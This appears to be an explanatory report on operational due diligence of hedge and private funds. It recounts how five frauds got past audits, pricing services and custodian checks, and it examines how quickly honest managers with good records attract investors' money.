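If a fund valued a company at $12 million and sold it three months later for $10 million, the valuation was 20% above the sale price. One such sale could be bad luck, but five in a row suggest that the remaining holdings are also overvalued. This check covers only assets the fund has sold, so a manager can pass it by keeping the most overvalued ones.

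In Cambridge Associates' 2025 reviews, 81% of private credit funds hired an outside valuation agent, compared with 28% of venture capital funds. Practitioners in Boston said an agent's work could be "more formal than substantive", with the manager still deciding the price.

A case from a Cayman Islands conference shows why investors look at individual holdings. DiligenceVault's *GAIM Ops Cayman 2026* (2026) describes an investor that believed it had bought a portfolio of safe, secured loans. One borrower was in the middle of a restructuring and had stopped paying interest in cash, adding it to the debt instead. The manager cut the loan's value by only about 5% and reported the fund's NAV as flat. An investor who checked only that a valuation policy existed would have missed the problem.

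### Visit, veto and monitoring

A site visit can reveal that an office doesn't exist, or that staff cannot do the jobs listed on the organisation chart. A reviewer can ask an operations employee to log in to the bank's system and show how a payment works, which is harder to prepare in advance than a written answer. But a real office proves little about where clients' money is. Madoff's visitors could have toured a busy trading floor that had nothing to do with their accounts.

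In the SBAI survey, 60% of investors said they made site visits before investing with a new manager, and another 18% decided case by case. The operational due diligence team then usually reports to an investment committee. Speakers at the Cayman conference named findings that would end or nearly end a review, including unclear ownership, weak cash controls and undisclosed problems in the manager's background.

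Most ODD teams cannot veto an investment. Of the institutions with a dedicated team, 32% gave it a formal veto and 15% described an informal one. Among those with veto rights, 73% used them rarely or at most once a year. SBAI suggests that teams may resolve problems before a veto becomes necessary. That is plausible, but nobody counts the investments dropped earlier, so we can't tell from the survey whether vetoes are rare because the process works or because the teams are weak.

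After investing, some institutions ask the administrator every quarter to confirm the fund's cash, assets and performance. According to the Cayman account, they visit hedge funds and similar funds every 12 to 18 months and repeat background checks every two or three years. Changes of provider deserve attention because, in Brown and colleagues' sample, 18% of funds with legal or regulatory problems had switched a major vendor in the past three years, compared with 7% of the others. The fund may have moved to a better provider, or the old one may have resigned.

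An investor who discovers a problem may not be able to withdraw right away. The average fund in that sample allowed withdrawals about every 72 days and required 50 days' notice, so someone who had just missed a notice deadline could wait about four months.

### Do the reviews predict failure?

Brown and colleagues combined the findings into a single operational risk score, using facts such as whether the fund had a Big Four auditor (Deloitte, EY, KPMG or PwC), whether outsiders set its prices, whether it kept its own accounts, and whether the manager had misstated anything. They weighted these facts so that the score would correlate as strongly as possible with a set of public characteristics that earlier studies had linked to fund closures, such as small size and youth. The correlation was 0.48. The auditor influenced the score most, well ahead of misstatements.

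Funds with high scores later reported lower returns for the risks they took, and this result was strong (t-statistic of about 7). They were also more likely to stop reporting to the databases, which the researchers treated as failure, but this link was weaker (t-statistic of about 2). For comparison, the 2007–2009 financial crisis roughly doubled the failure rate whatever a fund's score.

The score is useful, but it may predict closures partly because of how the researchers built it. They tuned it to resemble the profile of small, young funds, which close more often anyway, and their test of closures did not control separately for size. A small honest fund with a local auditor would get a poor score. Most fund failures are not frauds, so the study doesn't show that ODD predicts theft. *Trust and delegation* (Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues, 2012), the published version of the study, also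 found that operational risk made poor performance and closure more likely.

More worryingly, investors put money into funds with high past returns regardless of the risk score. Funds that had been reviewed also attracted more money afterwards than similar funds that had not, although every report contained some warning sign. This data ends before most of the reforms that followed Madoff, and it covers all of a fund's investors, many of whom never saw the report. Most investors in the more recent AIMA and Marex survey did at least say that operational concerns put them off.

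### Late reviews and pressure to approve

Warnings had so little effect partly because of when reviews took place. On average, clients ordered reports just as a fund's returns and inflows peaked, when the reviewer's colleagues were keenest to invest. An ODD analyst who objects then has to argue against both a good record and a plan that colleagues have already made.

The SBAI survey suggests that this still happens. Just under a quarter of respondents had felt pressure to approve an investment despite the risks they had found, and one in seven preferred not to answer. Some said their organisation treated ODD as a box-ticking exercise or overlooked their findings once it had decided to invest. 41% said they did not always have enough time for a review.

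Practitioners in London said that a manager who refuses to fix a problem is usually testing whether the investor will walk away, and that late in a fundraising round the investor often won't. Starting the review earlier would help investors more than lengthening the questionnaire.

### The same few firms

Investors also rely heavily on a few service providers. With Intelligence's *The Billion Dollar Club service providers H1 2025* lists Citco as an administrator for 20% of hedge fund firms with at least $1 billion, and SS&C GlobeOp and Morgan Stanley for 19% each. In Cambridge Associates' sample of private investment funds, 64% used a Big Four auditor.

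Large providers have reputations to protect and turn away some clients, which is a good reason to prefer them. But a familiar name can persuade an investor not to read the contract, and a weakness in one administrator's procedures could affect a hundred firms. Consultants create a similar problem when investors share their reports, which the specialist firm in Brown and colleagues' study allowed for a fee. Sharing saves work, but those investors are relying on a single check, as Madoff's investors often did.

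### The burden on small managers

Reviews, like audits, cost proportionally more when a fund is small. An investor that won't own more than 10% of any fund can put $20 million into a $200 million fund but only $2 million into a $20 million fund. A $12,500 report costs 0.06% of the first investment and 0.6% of the second.

Small managers also have to pay for an administrator, an auditor and staff to answer investors' questions. Cambridge Associates accepts that valuation agents can be expensive for small venture funds, and that a reputable mid-sized auditor may suit them better than a Big Four firm. This is sensible, because an investor who insists on well-known firms will reject honest small funds along with the bad ones.

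Castle Hall sells one way to reduce this repetition. It reviews a manager once, and the manager shows investors a summary that Castle Hall says covers 55% to 65% of the usual questions. As with an audit, the manager chooses and pays the reviewer, though some managers charge the cost to the fund, so their clients pay for it. The summary could reasonably replace the questionnaire, but an investor should still contact the custodian directly.

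### AI-written answers and cloned voices

Since 2025, reviewers have had to doubt documents that once took some effort to fake. Castle Hall told Knab that it can easily tell when AI has filled in a questionnaire and considers this a red flag. That seems too strict as a general rule, because an accurate answer is no worse if software drafted it. Attendees at the Cayman conference said that software now answers 60% to 70% of standard questions, often from the manager's earlier answers.

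Problems arise when nobody compares a manager's answers with what the firm does. In DiligenceVault's account, reviewers described AI-written answers that misinterpreted the manager's own policies, compliance policies that the firm had never put into practice, and one person with three different titles in three documents. They also worried about invented organisations and faked video calls. These are anecdotes, and DiligenceVault gives no figures for how often such problems occur.

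Several investors responded by going back to site visits. Visits are harder for some investors than others, and practitioners in London said that European institutions travel to managers less often than American ones. Other investors, in New York, moved from occasional background checks to continuous ones. Reviewers in Boston used AI to help with this work by summarising court documents and searching for bad press, then judged the importance of the results themselves.

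When a fund receives new bank details for an investor or supplier, an employee is supposed to phone a known contact to confirm them before any money moves. Practitioners in London said that deepfakes were undermining these callbacks and that no accepted replacement existed. A cloned voice easily fools an employee who trusts an incoming call or dials the number in a fraudulent e-mail. If the employee dials a number that the firm recorded years earlier, the fraudster also has to intercept the call.

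Investors now also ask how managers use AI. Mercer, which advises pension funds, asks who is accountable for a manager's AI systems, how the firm tests them and what happens when they fail, according to its *AI in Operational Due Diligence*. Cambridge Associates found that 80% of private fund managers used AI in 2025 but only 49% had a formal policy on it. A private credit manager quoted in DiligenceVault's *2025 Global Manager Survey Insights* (2026) said that investors had asked whether the firm had an AI policy but had not asked for its views on AI-written answers.

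## Which frauds got past these checks?

In each of five frauds that came to light between 2012 and 2024, someone who was supposed to verify a manager's claims relied on information that the manager had falsified. The cases differ in whether the money existed and in how hard it would have been for an outsider to detect the fraud.

### Peregrine: forged bank statements

Peregrine Financial Group, a futures broker in Cedar Falls, Iowa, didn't sell a track record, but like a fund it had to show that its customers' cash was in the bank, separate from its own money. An outside accountant audited the firm, and the National Futures Association (NFA), the industry's self-regulator, inspected it.

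Russell Wasendorf, who owned the firm, gave both of them forged U.S. Bank statements. The statements eventually showed more than $200 million in the customers' account, but the account's average balance from May 2005 was about $15.7 million, according to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Wasendorf took more than $215 million. The CFTC later charged the accountant with failing to audit the firm properly.

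During an NFA audit in July 2012, Peregrine claimed to hold more than $220 million for customers but had about $5.1 million, according to Legal Newsline's *CFTC alleges fraud on part of Peregrine Financial*. Its chief, Wasendorf, attempted suicide on 9 July. InvestmentNews' *Peregrine chief Wasendorf lied to regulators, U.S. charges* (2012) reported that he had signed a statement admitting two decades of fraud. The CFTC (2012) sued him on 10 July.

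News reports linked the timing to the NFA's switch to electronic confirmation, in which the bank reports the balance directly to the regulator. Wasendorf's forgeries worked only while the statements passed through his hands. They went undetected for three and a half years after Madoff's arrest, even though that case had given regulators good reason to get balances directly from banks.

### The Kamboj brothers: a forged audit

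In May 2021 Akshay Kamboj, who traded currencies with his brother Dev, asked Evan Katz, a New York hedge fund marketing consultant, to help them raise money. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2024), he sent a report claiming average returns of 78.71% a year from 2018 to 2020. He also sent a list of 793 trades, supposedly made in an account at a Swiss broker, with total profits of more than $11.8 million.

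| Trades on the list | Claimed profit | What the broker's records showed |
|---|---|---|
| 695 trades dated before 19 November 2019 | Over $6.9 million | The account had not opened yet |
| 81 later trades | $3.8 million | No matching trades |
| 17 later trades | Almost $1 million | Real trades that made $86.73 in total |

The brothers also left out at least 20 real trades, which had lost more than $19,000. They actually lost almost $20,000 in that account. Anyone who had asked the broker for the account's opening date could have ruled out 88% of the trades on the list.

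Katz became a co-founder of their fund and asked for an auditor's report on the past returns. The SEC alleged that the brothers gave him one forged in the name of a real accounting firm, without telling him it was fake. The brothers controlled the contact address given for the firm's partner.

A hedge fund data service then compared the invented returns with its database while demonstrating its product, and the brothers used screenshots of the result to claim that the fund was the world's best performer. A second service gave the fund eight awards based on the same returns.

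Three prospective clients tried to check the audit, with different results:

- An investment adviser wrote to the address it had been given and received a confirmation the same day. Clients it and its affiliates referred invested more than $9 million, over half of the fund's money.
- An investor asked for the auditor to join a call with its lawyer. Akshay Kamboj told Katz to stop pursuing that investor, who did not invest.
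- Another investor also wrote to the address on the accounting firm's own website and insisted on a video call. The brothers cancelled the call, and the investor stayed out.

All three asked who had done the audit, but only the adviser let the brothers control the answer. The SEC suggested that the brothers avoided the video call because the partner's photograph was on the accounting firm's website.

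The fund raised about $16 million and traded with real money from September 2022, but its returns never matched the invented record. It lost about 40% over four months in late 2023, and investors asked for their money back. The prime broker froze the account in early 2024, after what the SEC called "revelations of potential fraudulent conduct". About $7.9 million remained of the $12 million that investors had put in and not withdrawn.

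Each brother had received about $115,000 in fees. In December 2025 a federal court ordered each to pay $741,000, according to Bloomberg Law's *Brothers to Each Pay SEC $741,000 in Securities Fraud Suit* (2025). It was a default judgment, so the SEC's allegations never went to trial. Katz settled with the SEC in 2024 and has since failed to get his penalty reduced, according to Knab's *Evan Katz loses second bid to unwind 2024 SEC settlement* (2026).

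### Virgil Sigma: invented balances at crypto exchanges

Stefan Qin ran a crypto fund called Virgil Sigma. He told investors that it used arbitrage, buying coins on platforms where they were cheap and selling them where they cost more. The SEC (2020) alleged that he claimed to use more than 40 platforms and to have lost money in only one month.

The U.S. Department of Justice (DOJ) said Qin had falsely reported returns of 48.7% for February and 35.5% for April 2017. Earning 48.7% every month would multiply an investor's money by about 117 in a year. Trading on price gaps between exchanges might briefly earn that much on a small sum, but competitors would soon close the gaps.

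Qin had no independent custodian to contradict him. In 2019 investors received documents showing millions of dollars of assets at 39 platforms, including three of the largest in the United States. The fund held nothing at those three. Qin also used false balances to prepare investors' tax forms, so they may have paid tax on profits that never existed.

Checking 39 accounts sounds like a lot of work, but an investor didn't need to check them all. Suppose the balances at the three US platforms were false and the rest were real. An investor who picked three of the 39 at random would include at least one of the false balances only 22% of the time:

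1 − (36/39 × 35/38 × 34/37) = 0.22

Starting with the three large US platforms would have exposed the fraud with certainty, as long as the platforms answered the investor directly.

In March 2020 Virgil Capital's parent company stated in an SEC filing that the fund held $92.4 million, and in May the fund's records listed about 110 investors, according to the trade publication Chief Investment Officer. From mid-2020, investors who tried to withdraw money couldn't. The SEC obtained an asset freeze that December, and Qin later pleaded guilty. According to the DOJ, he had lost or spent nearly all of the investors' money, partly on property and on speculative crypto investments unrelated to arbitrage.

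### Infinity Q: real contracts at false prices

Infinity Q Capital Management was a registered adviser in New York with a mutual fund for ordinary savers and a private fund for wealthier ones. By 2021 it claimed that the two funds held about $3 billion in total, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Founder and former chief investment officer of Infinity Q pleads guilty*. Much of that was in private contracts with banks and other firms, and the payouts depended on how much markets moved. Nobody publishes a price for such contracts, so Infinity Q told investors that an independent service run by Bloomberg valued them.

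The valuation service did the calculations, but Infinity Q's founder, James Velissaris, changed the inputs and manipulated the code. The SEC (2022) put the overvaluation at more than $1 billion.

Suppose a contract pays $1 million for each percentage point by which a market's volatility over the next year exceeds 20%. If traders expect volatility of 21%, the contract is worth about $1 million. If the manager enters 26% into an outside service's formula, the formula gives $6 million. Either way, the manager can truthfully tell investors that an outside service values the contract.

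A better check is to compare the fund's valuation of the contract with its trading partner's. Whatever one side gains, the other loses, so the two valuations should add up to about zero. If the fund values the contract at $6 million and the bank on the other side records a debt of $1 million, the valuations are $5 million apart and at least one is wrong. The partner's valuation serves the same purpose as the DTC's share records did for Madoff's shares.

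False prices also move money from investors who stay to those who leave. If the two funds together reported $3 billion but held $2 billion, and investors with 20% of the shares withdrew, they would receive $600 million instead of the $400 million they were due. The remaining investors would have $1.4 billion, while their statements showed $2.4 billion. Their loss would grow from 33% to 42% of the reported value.

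Scott Lindell headed the firm's risk, operations and compliance functions and sat on the committee that oversaw valuations. A due diligence questionnaire would list these as four safeguards, but they all depended on him. The SEC (2022) alleged that he was negligent and failed to act properly on multiple red flags.

The scheme lasted from at least February 2017 to February 2021. It ended after SEC staff questioned the valuations and the mutual fund stopped allowing withdrawals. According to the SEC, Velissaris had collected more than $26 million in profit distributions. A judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison in 2023. Investors also sued the funds' administrator, accountant and underwriter, according to Hedge Fund Law Report's *Investors in InfinityQ Funds Pursue Follow-On Class Action*.

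### Structured Alpha: real returns with hidden risks

Allianz Global Investors US, part of the German insurer Allianz, sold its Structured Alpha funds to about 114 institutions, including pension funds for teachers and bus drivers. Investors put in about $11 billion and paid more than $550 million in fees. The trades were real and Allianz had a strong reputation, but the fund managers lied about how much investors could lose in a crash.

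The strategy traded options, with hedges meant to limit losses if the market fell sharply. In late 2015, as those hedges became more expensive, lead manager Gregoire Tournant secretly bought cheaper ones that gave much less protection, according to DOJ's *Three Portfolio Managers and Allianz Global Investors U.S. Charged*.

A simplified example shows why investors couldn't see this in the returns. Suppose an index stands at 100, and a fund sells puts with a strike of 90 for $1. It promises to buy puts with a strike of 80, which cost $0.40, but instead buys puts with a strike of 60 for $0.10.

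| Index at expiry | Result with the promised hedge | Result with the cheaper hedge |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | +$0.60 | +$0.90 |
| 85 | −$4.40 | −$4.10 |
| 65 | −$9.40 | −$24.10 |

The fund with the cheaper hedge does slightly better unless the market falls very far, so taking more of this risk improves its track record until such a fall. A custodian would still confirm every position, and an administrator could calculate the NAV correctly every month.

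Investors rightly asked how the funds would do in a crash, but the managers altered the risk reports, including the projected crash losses. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, they also overstated how much independent oversight the funds received. The SEC found that they had told investors certain funds would stop growing at $9 billion, then exceeded that limit by more than $3 billion. Investors could have calculated the crash losses from a full list of the options, or hired someone to do it, without using the managers' reports.

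The market crash of March 2020 exposed the risk. Five of the funds lost between 49% and 97% of their value in that quarter, according to The Wealth Advisor. The pandemic explains when the losses came, but not why the managers had already altered the reports. Tournant's side called the criminal case an attempt to "criminalize the impact" of an unprecedented market upheaval, but he pleaded guilty in 2024. Allianz and its US business agreed to pay over $5 billion to the victims, Opalesque reported.

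### How the failures came to light

| Case | Money involved | Control in place | How it failed | How long it lasted | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peregrine | Over $215 million taken | Audit and regulator's inspections | They relied on forged bank statements | About 20 years | Regulator's move to ask banks directly |
| Infinity Q | About $3 billion reported, over $1 billion of it false | Outside pricing service | The founder changed the inputs | At least 4 years | SEC staff's questions about valuations |
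| Structured Alpha | About $11 billion invested | Risk reports and company oversight | The managers altered the reports | About 6 years | March 2020 crash |
| Virgil Sigma | $92 million reported | List of balances at exchanges | The manager supplied the list | Almost 4 years | Investors who couldn't withdraw |
| Kamboj brothers | $16 million raised | Audit of past returns | The brothers forged it and answered questions about it | Under 2 years from the first pitch | Trading losses and withdrawals |

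Regulators' checks ended the frauds at Peregrine and Infinity Q. In the other three, investors discovered the problem after losing money or while trying to withdraw it. Two of the Kamboj brothers' prospective investors ran a check that worked but, like Renaissance with Madoff, they protected only themselves, and the fund kept going for about nine months after the cancelled video call.

All of the failed controls would have passed a checklist that covered only whether a control existed. In four of the cases, an investor or regulator could have done better by getting one figure from a bank, broker, exchange or trading partner with no reason to lie. Checking Structured Alpha would have taken more work, because its positions were real and someone had to calculate what they would lose in a crash.

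### Did outside checks end invented returns?

The evidence only partly supports the reassuring lesson investors could draw from Infinity Q and Structured Alpha, that independent checks ended invented trading records like Madoff's and pushed fraud towards hard-to-value assets, small funds and altered documents.

If the charges are true, the clearest counterexample is Backward Hat Capital, an Indianapolis firm. The SEC (2026) alleges that, starting in July 2022, the firm raised about $560 million from more than 2,000 investors by claiming that an "AI-driven" algorithm always earned at least 6% a month from currency trading. *2 Indiana Men Charged Over $600M Forex Ponzi Scheme* (Kim, 2026) reports that prosecutors put the total at more than $600 million.

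According to the SEC, the firm hardly traded. It allegedly used more than $250 million to pay earlier investors and sent more than $220 million to the founders and their companies. In May 2026 an employee proposed reporting a 10.01% return for one fund, according to Infobae's *Acusan a un patrocinador de IndyCar de inventar por texto los rendimientos* (2026). Phillip Williams, one of the founders, learned that the previous month's return was 9.51% and allegedly chose 9.91%.

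A supposedly independent audit report valued one fund's holdings at $246 million on a date when the bank account held one dollar. The SEC alleges that the report's author was not an accountant and ran another business with Williams. Williams worked for a registered advisory firm until January 2025, and the SEC says at least five of his clients there invested.

The scheme had trouble paying withdrawals in the summer of 2026, and federal agents arrested the two founders on 18 November, according to Infobae's *Un asesor financiero fue acusado de una estafa de USD 600 millones* (2026). Both cases are still open.

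Smaller alleged inventions also continue:

- The SEC accused a California trader of raising about $43 million from over 400 investors between 2018 and 2024 by promising returns of 20% to 40% a year (SEC's *Sudheesh Nambiar* (2026)).
- It accused a college student in Tulsa of raising $7.8 million for two funds with fabricated returns and altered records, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC accuses college student of siphoning nearly $7 million* (2026).
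- In September 2026 prosecutors charged a New York hedge fund manager whose business focused on social media and crowdsourcing. They said he had persuaded clients to leave millions of dollars with him by reporting high returns that weren't real, as Brush (2026), in *Social Media-Focused Fund Founder Bilked Clients, Feds Say*, reported.

Outside checks therefore didn't end invented returns. But Backward Hat's alleged $560 million is much smaller than Madoff's $19.7 billion of liabilities, and none of the invented records described here belonged to a fund whose assets an independent custodian had confirmed. This fits the view that checks work when someone carries them out. The evidence is partly circular, though, because an investigator who finds invented assets will usually conclude that the check was not independent. A fairer test would select funds by the administrators, custodians and auditors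 listed on their Forms ADV, then count later frauds among them.

There is better evidence that fraud moved to hard-to-value assets. Infinity Q sustained about $1 billion in false value for years despite having an administrator, an accountant and a pricing service. In September 2026 the SEC (2026) charged Meyer Global Management, whose funds held stakes in companies not yet listed on an exchange, with misusing clients' assets and sending inflated account statements. But managers also overvalued such assets before 2008, so these cases show a continuing weakness and not necessarily a change.

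The evidence that fraud moved to small funds after Madoff's arrest is weak. Small managers do appear often in the later cases. In July 2026, for example, the CFTC accused one in North Carolina of faking profits while losing $8.6 million (Romero 2026, *CFTC alleges North Carolina fund manager faked profits, lost $8.6 million*). But Structured Alpha had 114 institutional clients, and prosecutors have accused an executive of Prophecy Asset Management of helping to defraud investors of $294 million (DOJ, *Co-Founder and CEO of Investment Fund Charged in $294 Million Securities Fraud*). Small frauds were also common before Madoff's arrest.

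Madoff's firm printed altered documents by the million, and some fraudsters now forge the evidence that investors learned to ask for after Madoff, such as auditors' reports. According to *SEC charges "world's largest hedge fund" that used its own filings* (Knab, 2026), BG Wealth, an alleged $130 million scheme, used false regulatory filings and fake SEC certificates as proof.

### Frauds that nobody has found

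All of this evidence comes from discovered frauds, which may differ from those still running. Suppose 100 managers start inventing assets and another 100 start overvaluing real ones. Each year, investigators catch 30% of the first group still operating and 10% of the second. After five years they will have caught about 83 managers who invented assets and 41 who overvalued them, so inventing assets will look about twice as common even though the two groups started out equal.

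Frauds that invent assets are probably easier to expose than those that overvalue real ones, at least when they promise high returns. A manager with no assets fails as soon as too many clients withdraw, while one who overvalues real assets can keep paying clients for longer, and a rising market may eventually make the false prices true. Fraud involving hard-to-value assets may therefore be more common than the known cases suggest. But a fraud with invented assets can also last a long time if the returns it claims are modest, as Madoff's did.

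Known cases also understate how long frauds last. Suppose investigators catch 10% of the remaining frauds each year, so the average fraud lasts ten years. Of the frauds that began in 2018, they would have caught 57% by 2026, and those would have lasted about four years on average. Infinity Q and Virgil Sigma both lasted about four years, and so, allegedly, did Backward Hat. Checks may have improved, but slow checks would produce the same pattern, because longer frauds that started at the same time would still be undiscovered.

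Regulators could get a better estimate by choosing funds at random and confirming their holdings with outside firms. If they checked 300 funds and found no invented assets, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of funds were inventing them (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). There could still be dozens of frauds among several thousand funds. The result would also cover only the kinds of fund on the list that regulators drew from, which might not include a scheme like Backward Hat.

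## How quickly can a manager with a real record raise money?

An honest manager has to pass the same checks as a fraudster, but must earn the returns first. Good returns usually bring in new money within a year or two. The amount depends on who the investors are and how well they already know the manager.

### Savers reward the top funds

Mutual funds are the simplest case because ordinary savers can buy them on any working day. Sirri and Tufano (1998), in *Costly Search and Mutual Fund Flows*, studied 690 US share funds between 1971 and 1990. They measured each year's new money as:

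inflow = (assets at year end − assets at start × (1 + return)) / assets at start

Sirri and Tufano ranked each fund's return against those of similar funds, then looked at its inflow the following year. A fund that starts with $100 million, gains 20% and ends with $150 million has an inflow of 30%.

| Improvement in a fund's ranking | Extra inflow the following year |
|---|---|
| From the bottom to the 20th percentile | Close to zero |
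| From the 20th to the 80th percentile | About 10% of assets |
| From the 80th percentile to the top | About 33% of assets |

Savers hardly distinguished between bad funds and terrible ones, but they quickly put money into the best. Among the top funds, the latest year's ranking mattered roughly three times as much as the ranking in either of the two years before it.

Publicity also mattered. Few savers have time to compare hundreds of funds, and funds with more media coverage or a larger parent company grew faster. Good returns brought in the most money at funds with high fees, and Sirri and Tufano took high fees as a sign of heavy marketing.

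According to *Changes in Mutual Fund Flows and Managerial Incentives* (2010), inflows became less sensitive to high returns after 2000, so savers may be less drawn to a strong record now. Yadav and Covachev (2017), in *On the relation between flows and performance in the mutual fund industry*, separated purchases from withdrawals and found that poor returns lead existing investors to withdraw money.

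### Hedge funds with good records

Fung, Hsieh and colleagues (2006), in *Hedge Funds*, studied 1,603 funds of funds, which invest in hedge funds, from 1995 to 2004. Each year they used the previous two years' returns to find funds with "alpha", meaning returns that the fund's exposure to shares, bonds and other market risks could not explain. About 22% of the funds had alpha.

On average, investors added 29.7% to the assets of the funds with alpha in the following year. The average inflow to the other funds was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Within five years, 7% of the funds with alpha were liquidated, compared with 22% of the others.

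Investors put money into the funds with alpha whether or not the latest quarter had been good. Investors in the other funds chased returns, adding about 18% to the best performers and withdrawing 8.5% from the worst.

Investors don't always measure skill this carefully. A study republished by Hedge Fund Alpha found that returns adjusted only for stock market movements best explained hedge fund inflows. A manager who earns steady income from another well-known risk can therefore get credit for skill.

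The 29.7% figure is the best available guide to how much money a good hedge fund record attracts, but it is probably too high for today. Hedge fund assets grew from $72 billion to over $670 billion in the decade the study covers, so money was unusually easy to raise.

### Capacity

A strategy's capacity is the amount of money it can manage before it stops beating the alternatives. Large orders push prices up when a fund buys and down when it sells, so a strategy that trades often has less capacity. If a fund spreads its money equally over N shares, holds each for H days, and never accounts for more than a fraction p of a share's daily trading volume V, then:

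capacity = N × V × p × H / 2

The division by two is there because the fund has to buy and sell each holding. With 40 shares that each trade $50 million a day, and a limit of 5% of volume, the results are:

| Average holding period | Capacity |
|---|---|
| 1 day | $50 million |
| 10 days | $500 million |
| 60 days | $3 billion |

A day trader with an excellent record on $1 million may therefore have nothing to offer a pension fund that wants to invest $100 million.

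Berk and Green (2002), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*, argued that investors will keep adding money to a skilled manager's fund until it has no advantage left. Take a manager whose ideas beat the market by six percentage points a year before costs. If trading costs rise by one point for every $100 million managed and the fee is 2%, investors' extra return is:

extra return = 6 − (assets / $100 million) − 2

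At $100 million, investors beat the market by three points. At $400 million they only match it, so new money should stop arriving. The manager, who now collects $8 million a year, gets all the benefit of the skill. This explains how investors can sensibly chase past returns even though those returns don't predict future ones.

The model also explains why an early record matters so much. A good year raises investors' estimate of the manager's skill, but only partly, because some of the result is luck:

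weight on the latest year = s² / (s² + σ²)

Here s is investors' uncertainty about the manager's skill and σ is the spread in annual results due to luck. If s is 4 points and σ is 15, the weight is 6.6%. A year that beats expectations by 15 points raises the estimate of skill by one point, from six to seven, and the fund's natural size from $400 million to $500 million. After ten years of returns, s falls to about 3 points, and an equally good year would justify only $60 million more.

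The hedge fund data support part of this argument. Among funds with alpha, those with below-average inflows had a 34% chance of still having it in the next two-year period, compared with 22% for those with high inflows. But funds with alpha were twice as likely as other funds to have it later (28% against 14%), so money did not arrive fast enough to remove their advantage. Berk and Green regard such predictability as a sign that investors are slow to move their money.

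Their model also assumes that investors know as much as the manager does, which rules out dishonest managers.

Firms can get around the limit on a fund's size by starting another fund. *Growing the Asset Management Franchise* (Fung, Hsieh and colleagues) found that hedge fund firms used a successful first fund to sell later ones, which had higher fees, stricter withdrawal terms and larger inflows, but underperformed. Size may also be limiting the largest firms, since the 100 largest hedge funds lagged the wider sector in the first half of 2026 (Randall, 2026, *Top 100 global hedge funds lag broader sector in H1 2026*), though half a year is weak evidence.

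### New managers perform best before institutions arrive

*The performance of emerging hedge funds and managers* (Aggarwal and Jorion, 2010) found that hedge funds outperform in their first two to three years. Each further year of age reduces returns by 0.42 percentage points on average, and funds that start well can keep outperforming for up to five years. Small funds can trade more nimbly, and new managers have more to gain from good results.

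An earlier draft covered 923 funds from 1996 to 2006. LeCompte's *The Outperformance of (Truly) New Hedge Funds* reports an extra return of 4.31% in the first year and only 0.38% after the second. An investor who waits three years for proof would miss most of it.

Aggarwal and Jorion had to correct for a bias that makes new funds look better than they are. Managers who start well often join a commercial database later and add their earlier returns, while those who fail never join. LeCompte reports that this inflates returns by about 5% a year, more than the first-year advantage.

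### The ordinary path

Most new managers start with their own money and that of friends, family and former colleagues. Institutions have traditionally wanted two or three years of returns. Investors in the AIMA and Marex survey wanted a shorter record, but a new investment also takes months to arrange. By the survey's averages, a manager who approaches investors only once the record is long enough would get the first institutional money after almost two years.

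A good record isn't enough for most institutions. In surveys from 2025, Hedgeweek found that 40% of allocators were looking for new managers. But 56% would accept only managers with institutional-grade service providers, and nearly three-quarters treated the lack of an independent administrator as an immediate red flag. A new firm has to pay for these services before the institutions' money arrives. If it charges the industry's average annual fee and breaks even at the survey's average of $82.9 million under management, its costs are about $1.1 million a year. With $25 million under management, the fee brings in only $330,000.

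Institutions have no agreed minimum fund size, but an institution that wants to invest $20 million and limits itself to 10% of any fund has to wait until the fund reaches $200 million. The manager may need money from institutions to reach that size.

Suppose a fund earns 10% a year and attracts the 29.7% inflow that Fung and colleagues found, so that its assets grow by 39.7% a year:

| Assets at launch | Years to reach $82.9 million | Years to reach $200 million |
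|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 6.3 | 9.0 |
| $25 million | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| $50 million | 1.5 | 4.1 |

Real funds grow less evenly than the table assumes. Sirri and Tufano found that smaller mutual funds attracted larger inflows relative to their size, which would shorten these times. But the table also assumes an unbroken run of good results, and most of the funds with alpha in one two-year period did not have it in the next, so many managers would close their funds long before the sixth year.

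Withdrawal terms also slow fundraising. Investors who want to move money from another fund may have to wait for a lock-up to end and then give notice, which together can take many months. Once the money arrives, the new manager's own lock-up prevents investors from withdrawing it if early returns are poor.

New managers also face plenty of competition. HFR reported that hedge fund launches and closures rose early in 2026, and Hedgeweek noted that large multi-manager firms, which divide their capital among many trading teams, were taking in significant amounts of money.

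### Billions before the first trade

A few managers skip this path. Michael Gelband, a former executive at the multi-manager firm Millennium, started ExodusPoint in 2018 with $8 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Jain Hedge Fund Costs Cut Into $750 Million Profits Last Year*. ExodusPoint had no returns of its own, so he raised the money on his reputation and contacts. Its early annual returns were mostly in single digits. It gained 18% in 2025, its best year, and managed about $12 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Bridgewater, D.E. Shaw Among Top Hedge Fund Gainers Of 2025*. Its assets have grown only 5% to 6% a year since the launch, which investment returns alone could explain.

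Bobby Jain, formerly Millennium's co-chief investment officer, raised $5.3 billion for Jain Global in 2024. His timing helped, because Citadel, Millennium and D.E. Shaw had stopped actively raising money or were returning it, and investors needed somewhere else to put some of that cash.

Jain Global found it easier to raise money than to invest it. It had invested only about $2 billion at the start of 2025 and about $5 billion by the end, but it paid the costs of a full-sized firm all year. Its London office alone employed 89 people at an average of £611,000 each (Butcher, 2026, *Hedge fund Jain Global paid £611k per head in London*), or about £54 million in total. The firm made about $750 million from trading in 2025, and investors received roughly a quarter of it, a return of 3.7%.

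Millennium returned 10.5% that year (Finance News Network, *Jain Global Pivots to Millennium Exclusive Management*). Singapore's sovereign wealth fund withdrew $250 million early in 2026. In April, Jain Global agreed to return the outside money in its main fund and, apart from one specialist fund, to manage money only for Millennium (Hu, Kumar and Ramli, *Jain Global expands staff, office space in Asia ahead of Millennium tie-up*). Jain's reputation raised the money but could not make up for poor returns for even two years.

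Situational Awareness LP grew even faster. Its founder, Leopold Aschenbrenner, was a former OpenAI researcher in his early twenties with no professional investing experience, according to The Straits Times' *Who is Leopold Aschenbrenner and why is Wall Street watching?*. In June 2024 he published a 165-page essay predicting rapid progress in AI. He started the fund that year with backing from the founders of the payments company Stripe, among others, and it grew from hundreds of millions of dollars to tens of billions in about two years, according to *Situational Awareness, the hedge fund making headlines, explained* (Buchwald, 2026).

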